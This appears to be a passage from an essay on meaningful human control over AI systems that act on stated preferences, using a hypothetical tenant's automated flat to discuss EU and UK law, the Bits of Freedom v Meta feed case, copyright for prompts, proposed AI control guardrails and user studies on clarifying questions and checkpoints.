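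The tenant's system would seldom make a decision that meets the threshold for Article 22. Refusing to renew her lease would count, and cutting off her heating over an unpaid bill probably would too, but delivering lentils or putting her on the frugal plan for one evening would not. Over three years, such evenings would determine a good deal about how she lives, but Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so it offers little protection in an environment made up of thousands of small ones.

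The landlord also couldn't present her three words, "comfortable, cheap, healthy", as consent, because explicit consent under the GDPR has to be specific and they don't mention automated decisions. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives companies more freedom to make significant automated decisions unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

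### The right to refuse profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is more useful to someone who wants to change a feed. Three of its articles bear on settings:

- *Article 25* bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. One of its examples is asking someone repeatedly to make a choice she has already made.
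- *Article 27* requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine their recommendations, along with any options for changing them. If there are several options, people must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the recommendations.
- *Article 38* requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

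A smaller platform with only one way of ranking posts therefore doesn't have to offer a choice, and Reviglio and Fabbri doubt that such platforms will do so voluntarily. Article 25 probably doesn't cover the home assistant that suggests a new grocer every evening until the tenant gives in, though it seems well suited to that case. It applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store what their users provide and spread it to the public.

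Article 38 lets people refuse a feed built from inferred preferences, but it doesn't oblige the platform to follow the preferences they state. Someone who wants more local news and fewer crime stories has a right to a feed that ignores her profile, but that feed may well contain just as many crime stories.

Chinese rules come closer to a right to correct the profile. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how platforms in China let users select and remove the tags representing their inferred interests. On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, users can open the category "food delicacies", choose between subjects such as finding restaurants and buying ingredients, and set the weight of each. Users are limited to the categories the platform offers, and censorship restricts what those categories can contain. Still, they can adjust the weights directly, which European law doesn't require any platform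 to allow.

### How long does a choice last?

In September 2025 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not save people's choice of feed. Both offered a feed without profiling, but the profiled one came back whenever someone moved to another section or reopened the app. Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that Meta had hidden the option behind a logo, and that people who used it lost direct access to features such as messages.

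The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the ruling depended on what counts as a choice. A user selects the feed without profiling by a deliberate act, and Meta couldn't treat her moving around the app as a decision to switch back. The court added that having to choose again each time causes "choice fatigue" and conflicts with Article 25. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) describes settings that don't persist as a dark pattern, or deceptive design.

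In the earlier formula for decisive preferences, the user's preference $p$ determined which kind of feed she saw until she closed the app. The company's will $c$ then determined it again. She could restore her choice in a few seconds, but the evidence on defaults suggests that many people wouldn't keep doing so.

The court ordered Meta to make the choice persist and make it easy to access, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, notes that the order protects Dutch users. Meta objected that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections at the end of October. Fabbri points out that, together, these arguments meant Meta would never have had to comply.

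A second ruling gave Meta until the end of December to make the changes. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

### What the appeal left open

On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), says that the old maximum was too weak an incentive, given Meta's finances and how soon it would be reached. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 averaged more than €10 million every forty minutes. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days and would reach the new one after 100, and further delay would then cost it nothing more under that order.

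Before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and said it would contest that finding in full proceedings instead. The judges therefore concentrated on urgency and penalties, and didn't reconsider what Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA require.

The judges did reject a complaint about design. Bits of Freedom argued that people wouldn't realise that a small downward arrow next to "For You" in Instagram's iPhone app led to another feed, but the judges thought the arrow was a familiar sign for a menu. They didn't consider the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had never based a specific claim on them. So it remains unclear whether a platform may remember a person's choice of feed but make that feed less convenient to use.

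Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reconsider the facts. Fabbri expects that a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how the rest of the EU applies the DSA, while a win for Meta might bring back the old feeds. Meta maintains that the European Commission and other regulators should handle such questions, not national courts. Fabbri replies that the DSA also allows private lawsuits. Meta has a practical point, because a user's choice of feed can now persist in Rotterdam but not in Antwerp, but the Commission could fix that by requiring platforms to keep users' choices throughout the EU.

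In August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta now seemed to comply with all the orders. Checking this took months of testing, with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different people different versions of the same screen, so the testers couldn't easily distinguish a breach from a bug or an experiment. An ordinary user would have had little chance of telling from her own phone whether Meta was complying.

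The case was about choosing between whole feeds. It doesn't obviously prevent Threads from dropping a request after seven days, because the user knows when she makes it that it will expire. But the principle that a choice stands until the person changes it would also suit the tenant's flat. If her system stopped giving weight to "cheap" after a month without telling her, she would have the same complaint as the Instagram users, but she couldn't rely on the same law.

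The Digital Fairness Act might eventually help her. The European Commission began planning it after a 2024 review found gaps in consumer law, including on deceptive design, addictive features and personalised offers that exploit people's weaknesses. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law, so companies won't have to follow it soon.

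### Are prompts enough to make someone an author?

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. This is almost exactly the question of whether saying what you want is enough for control, but the conclusion covers only works such as pictures and texts.

The Office's main reason is that prompts work like instructions. They convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how those ideas are expressed. The Office compared prompting to hiring an artist. A client who describes the painting she wants, even in detail, doesn't usually become its author.

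The Office illustrated the gap with a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the lighting, fog and framing, but not the cat's breed, size or pose. The system supplied those details and also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. The details missing from the prompt resemble the settings that the tenant's three words leave open.

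The Office also counted unpredictability against prompts, because the same words can produce different pictures. It likened repeated attempts to rolling the dice again, and it didn't think that picking the best result made someone an author. But it accepted that people can own what they contribute in other ways, for example by uploading their own drawing or by editing and arranging what the system produces. It left open whether future systems might give users enough control through prompts to count as authors.

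Jason Allen is challenging this position in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he says he entered at least 624 prompts to make it. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts that the image generator Midjourney had produced. Allen sued in September 2024, in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, arguing that he had a definite vision and used the system to realise it. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025. In a better-known case, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the appeals court that ruled against him in March 2025 didn't have to decide how much a human must contribute.

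Some Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-assisted images. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man called Li held the copyright in a portrait of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that his choice of prompts and settings, and the way he kept adjusting them, reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70, because a blogger had used the portrait without permission. A court in Changshu also protected an AI-assisted picture in 2025.

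But a court in Zhangjiagang, China, refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, partly because the designer had no records showing how the prompts had influenced the pictures. The Chinese cases thus depend heavily on evidence of what the person did while making the work, whereas the American position depends more on how predictable the result was.

### How far does the comparison with authors go?

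The Copyright Office is right that a few words leave many results open and that something else picks one of them. This is true of the tenant's dinner as well as the cat. But she may still have control over her dinner, because people can control things they haven't authored. Someone who commissions a portrait has a lot of control over what ends up on her wall, even though the painter is the author, because she can choose the painter, ask for changes and reject the result.

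Choosing among results can also be a powerful form of control. Suppose that only one in 200 of the pictures Allen's system made would have satisfied him, and that his wording had no effect at all. After 624 attempts, the chance that he would have seen at least one such picture is

$$1 - 0.995^{624} \approx 0.96$$

He would almost certainly get a picture he liked without having steered the system. This supports the Office's view that persistence doesn't prove authorship. But someone who just wants a nice picture, or a basket of groceries, may only need to be able to say no until something suitable turns up. The tenant can't do this if the system acts before she sees what it has chosen.

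A high threshold is also reasonable for copyright because an author can stop other people from copying her work, so officials have to consider what everyone else would lose. Nobody needs that kind of protection from a tenant who controls her own heating. If a picture has no author, anyone can use it, but if the tenant doesn't control the heating, the landlord or the vendor probably does.

The comparison fits best where a choice has what Scanlon calls representative value, as with the present for the tenant's sister. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) ties authorship to whether a person's judgment and reasons shape the work. It makes sense to ask that about a present, but it is odd to ask it about a warm bedroom.

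### The Manchester Compact

The broadest recent proposal on human control is British prime minister Andy Burnham's call, on 30 November 2026, for an international agreement based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that Burnham will host the group's summit in Manchester that November.

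*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the "Manchester Compact". The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham is mainly worried about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement, so it is reasonable that a short announcement about that danger doesn't discuss thermostats. But governments would have to define the first guardrail more precisely before anyone could check whether a company had met it.

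The announcement doesn't define control or specify who "we" are. "We" could mean the people who use a system, the people it affects, its developers or elected governments, and these groups often want different things. "What we want" could mean what people say, what their behaviour suggests or what they would want with better information. Being able to step in could mean anything from approving each action to switching off a system after it has done damage. The announcement also doesn't address whether people can voluntarily hand over control, as the employees in Project Deal did when they let their agents trade without checking back.

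Even a narrow reading would be hard to satisfy. In a letter to Burnham quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If "we" includes everyone else, developers would also need to know whose wishes to follow when people disagree.

The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and they may answer some of these questions. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, considers the support of the United States and China essential to any agreement.

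The Dumfries House Principles, a separate British initiative, are more specific about one kind of control. King Charles helped to bring them about, and they appeared on 4 December 2026 after talks that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), they state that anyone facing a very serious decision that AI helped to make, for instance about medical treatment, schooling or a court case, should be able to appeal to a human. Article 22 of the GDPR already requires something similar for some decisions, but the principles are voluntary and nobody checks whether companies follow them.

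Governments could strengthen the Compact by writing it into law. They would then have to decide who must be able to intervene. If the law required only that the developer or vendor be able to intervene, the tenant's flat could meet the first guardrail even if she had no way to turn up the heat.

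## What must be added to stated preferences?

A dial would let the tenant turn up the heat in a flat that otherwise acts on "comfortable, cheap, healthy", but it wouldn't give her any control over her groceries or her news. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a more general answer. To give engineers something to build, they turned tracking and tracing into four properties that a system can have to varying degrees. They think a system must have each of the four to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but they accept that having all four may not be enough.

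### Four properties to build in

*A bounded moral domain.* Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which a self-driving car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what a system ought and ought not to do there. The flat's system might be free to choose dinners but never to send the tenant's medical records to a grocer, even if that made the dinners healthier. Software can enforce some limits, as aircraft do when they block commands that would take them outside their safe range. Moral limits are less precise, so people must be able to decide when the system should depart from them.

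The people and the system need compatible models of the task, of who is doing what, and of each other's limits. A car can crash because the driver thinks the car is steering itself while its software treats the driver as being in charge. In the flat, the tenant may ask for "healthy" food because of her blood pressure while the system counts calories. The system would then rate a salty, low-calorie soup as a success.

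*Ability and authority.* Nobody should have to answer for something they have no authority over, or have authority over something they are unable to control:

$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

Ability includes having enough time and information. A driver warned at the last second has the authority to brake but not enough time to do it. If the tenant can veto any meal but never sees the ingredients, she has authority without ability, and the vendor can't fairly blame her for a salty diet.

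A system that acts on stated preferences also needs links between its actions and the people responsible for them. Whoever sets the weight on "cheap" should know at the time that some flats will get colder and that he or she is answerable for it. When a tenant wakes up cold, someone should be able to trace the cold back to that decision, which requires a record of design decisions as well as a log of what the boiler did. Tracing a result to a decision gets harder when the grocer's software and the thermostat's both contribute to it.

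### Trying the properties on a personal assistant

Kuilman and colleagues, who include Cavalcante Siebert, rewrite these properties for personal AI assistants. Users should know the assistant's duties, be able to ask about its plans, and understand where those plans lead. The user "or someone else" should be able to monitor its decisions and intervene. The tenant has reason to worry about that "someone else". Kuilman and colleagues also find the properties hard to apply because of problems with duties, idealisation and personalisation.

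A general assistant has no obvious domain, so somebody has to decide what its duties are. An assistant that bargains greedily for its user might accept a well-paid job with no prospects, and if everyone's assistant is greedy, everyone may end up worse off. An assistant that also considers other people could lose out to a greedy one, and its user could deny responsibility for a bad result by saying it was done for the greater good. Duties are easier to define for the flat because heating, food and news are a known domain, but somebody still has to decide whether the system may book the last evening delivery slot when a neighbour needs it more.

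*Idealisation* means serving the tenant's informed preferences. Suppose the system replaces her favourite soup because of the salt. If she can't see why, she can't tell a wise correction from a mistake, and she may accept a bad dinner because she assumes the system knows better. She could question it until she understood, but Kuilman and colleagues think this would take so long that it would defeat much of the system's purpose. If she instead accepts that she won't fully understand the system, it becomes harder for her to intervene.

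They briefly consider whether checking a preference might be much easier than working it out, which would avoid the problem, but call this unlikely. For the soup, this seems too pessimistic. The system may need months of shopping data to infer that she would want less salt, but she can check in seconds that one bowl contains half the daily amount her doctor recommended. Their worry is more convincing for her news, where the system may combine hundreds of small inferences and any short explanation would leave most of them out.

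*Personalisation* concerns whose preferences the assistant serves. Kuilman and colleagues imagine an assistant that doesn't offer its user plane tickets because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. Somebody may have meaningful control over that assistant, but its user doesn't. The more an assistant adapts to one person, the more sense it makes to hold her responsible for what it does, whereas a fault that every user encounters suggests the designer is responsible. People also differ in how well they can understand and correct a system, so a standard of control built around a typical user could leave others with less control than before.

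### Reasons that form along the way

The four properties are easiest to apply if the tenant already knows what she wants and why. Cao points out that people who make things with generative AI often don't. A painter may discover what she is after only when an unexpected picture appears. Cao therefore proposes *dynamic-reflexive tracking*, which has four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change during the process, instead of staying fixed at her first request or her past tastes.
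- She can consider these changes and accept or reject them.
- Her changed reasons make an actual difference to what happens next.
- She can reject a result in a way that alters what follows, and set a direction that the system never offered.

Personalised systems can easily fail the first condition. A system predicts what someone will like from what she liked before, offers more of the same, and counts her acceptance as further evidence of what she likes. Cao calls this a preference-locking loop. After a year, the tenant's system might predict her dinners almost perfectly, partly because it has never given her a reason to want anything else.

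Cao accepts incomplete explanations. "Something is wrong here" can express a reason if that reason shows up consistently in what a person rejects and revises. The person's reasons can also be shaped by outside influence. The third condition guards against reasons that people invent afterwards to justify a result they happened to like.

These conditions are about authorship, and Cao hasn't tested them on real creators. They matter little for a bedroom's temperature but could matter a good deal for food. Suppose the system sends the tenant a bitter salad she would never have bought. She likes it, realises she is bored with ready meals, and decides to learn to cook. A system that meets Cao's conditions would let her change her groceries to suit this new aim. But the vendor could also use surprises to sell things, so the system should label the dishes that are experiments and let her choose how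 many she gets.

### Six features for the flat

| Feature | What the tenant could do | Failure it addresses | Attention it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what was left open | Read a short monthly list of the assumptions that mattered most | Defaults that decide things unnoticed | A few minutes a month |
| Being asked when a gap matters | Say whether "cheap" means this week's bill or the year's | Trade-offs that somebody else settles for her | Some questions at the start, few later |
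| Refusing | Turn down a grocer once and not hear about it again | Suggestions that return until she gives in | Seconds each time |
| Reversing | Cancel an order or restore last week's settings | Systems that act before anyone reviews the plan | None until something goes wrong |
| Changing the objective | Add "I want to learn to cook" | Feeds and homes that repeat old tastes | Real thought, a few times a year |
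| Leaving | Go back to the valve and the corner shop | Dependence on the vendor's goodwill | None until she leaves, then perhaps a weekend |

A refusal should specify how long it lasts. "No lentils" might mean tonight or forever, and a system that guesses will sometimes be wrong, so it's probably worth asking people to choose with one extra tap.

Some actions can't be undone. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) mentions emails sent to the wrong person and permanently deleted files, and suggests that high-stakes actions could require confirmation however accurate the agent is. For the tenant, such actions might include sharing her health data or signing a year's contract with an energy supplier.

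Changing the objective means adding new terms, not just adjusting weights. In the earlier formula, the system scored each plan for comfort, cheapness and health. The tenant couldn't tell it that she wanted to learn to cook by adjusting those three weights, because learning to cook isn't a mixture of the three. She would need to add a term, $w_n\,n(a)$, where $n$ measures how well a plan serves her new aim and $w_n$ is its weight. She could do this in a sentence, though the system would still have to work out how to measure $n$.

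Some evidence suggests that people like this kind of control. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had people play a cooking game with an AI partner trained so that players could encourage or discourage particular behaviours, such as putting onions in the pot. Players found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could set these behaviours directly. This doesn't show that players set them well, and the behaviours in the game are simpler than a household's aims.

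The case for ensuring that the tenant can leave her system rests more on argument than on experiments. Virtual control requires that she could change the arrangement if it stopped suiting her, and moving to another system is one way to do that. But the more her system has adapted to her, the more she loses by leaving it. Stated preferences are easier to take with her, because she could give a new system a plain-language list of her requests and corrections, whereas one company's inferences from her behaviour may be useless to another.

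Kuilman and colleagues add that social pressure can keep people using a technology they would rather avoid. A washing machine is no improvement for someone who enjoys washing clothes by hand if her working day no longer leaves time for it. If nearby shops come to deal only with AI agents, the tenant will gain little from being free to switch hers off. A better interface can't relieve such pressure, and Kuilman and colleagues leave open whether meaningful human control can.

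### When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth the tenant's time if the system could easily be wrong and the mistake would matter to her. Suppose the system has to choose between two options, its best guess is right with probability $q$, and a wrong guess would cost her $s$. If her answer would settle the matter, the question is worth

$$V = (1-q)\,s$$

If the system is 60% sure that by "cheap" the user means the year's bill, and getting this wrong would cost her £50, asking is worth £20. If it has no idea which of two brands of oats she prefers, but she would pay only 10p to avoid the wrong one, asking is worth 5p, which is too little to justify making her read the question.

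The system can't know $s$ in advance, but it can learn to predict which questions matter. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, it did no better than before training, so it had learned to ask better questions. In a later test with 76 people, they got closer to a target picture with fewer questions and in less time. They had the picture in front of them, but the tenant has nothing similar for her ideal month, so some of her answers will be guesses.

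It also matters when an agent gets the information missing from a request. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 6,000 times on tasks with missing information, which they supplied at different points. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three tries 78% of the time if they learned the missing goal after 10% of the work, and 40% of the time if they never learned it. By 70% of the work, learning the goal no longer helped. Missing information about data, such as which file to use, stayed useful until about halfway. The pattern was weaker on other tasks, and in some of them even late information about the goal helped a lot.

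Left to themselves, the agents asked at poor times or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models that did ask raised their first question 43% to 50% of the way through on average. These models are about a year old, so the rates may well have changed. Either way, the tenant's system should find out what she means by "cheap" before it signs an energy contract, but it can wait to ask which bakery she likes until it first has to buy bread.

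### Questions can make people less careful

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, gives models credit for asking clarifying questions and takes off four points out of ten if a question misses the most important gap. This is a sensible way to test the question, but it doesn't measure what people do after they answer.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer offered a lock that the buyer could install themselves, as requested, but it would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

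| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |

People who had answered questions also felt better understood. Part of the rise in acceptance is probably harmless, because they got options that fitted their preferences, while the other group got options picked at random. More worryingly, people in the questioned group pointed out the mistake only 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about. Being asked about a topic seems to reassure people that the assistant has taken care of it.

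The requirements were on the screen beside the chat throughout, so reminding the tenant of hers may not be enough. If she has a nut allergy, software should check every basket for nuts and refuse to order any. That check belongs in the bounded domain. Her attention is better spent on trade-offs that software can't settle without her.

Explanations have a similar drawback. Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept both right and wrong advice more often, while links to sources helped them reject wrong answers. So the salt figure from the soup's label would probably help the tenant more than a fluent explanation about her heart.

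### Do the checks bring the work back?

If the tenant has to answer questions, read lists and confirm orders, she might wonder why she has a system at all. One participant in a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues objected to checking every step, saying "I'd rather do it myself". How much time the tenant spends depends on the design. In a hypothetical case where the system makes 20 decisions a day and she takes 15 seconds to approve each, she spends about 30 hours a year on approvals. If she instead reads a five-minute list every month and handles one question and one confirmation a week, at 30 seconds each, she spends less than two hours a year.

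Well-placed checks can save time. In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time when people checked at selected points than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the selected points. The saving was about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but late mistakes took slightly longer to deal with. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, so the benefit would be smaller with a reliable agent. Better agents will also make many confirmations unnecessary. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without error only 35% of the time, but with 99.9% accuracy per step, that rises to 99%.

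They won't make every question unnecessary, though. A flawless agent would still have to find out how much comfort the tenant would give up for a lower bill, and if Kozlovski is right that reasons can leave such choices open, there may be no answer until she gives one. She never delegated these questions, so the system isn't handing work back to her by asking them.

A more serious form of the objection is that even rare questions keep her on call, which may bother her more than the time they take. Someone coming home from a night shift may not want to discuss tariffs and can reasonably tell the system to stop asking. She would then leave more to its guesses, but she could still reverse an order, read the record or use the valve, because she can ignore all of these until she wants to use them.
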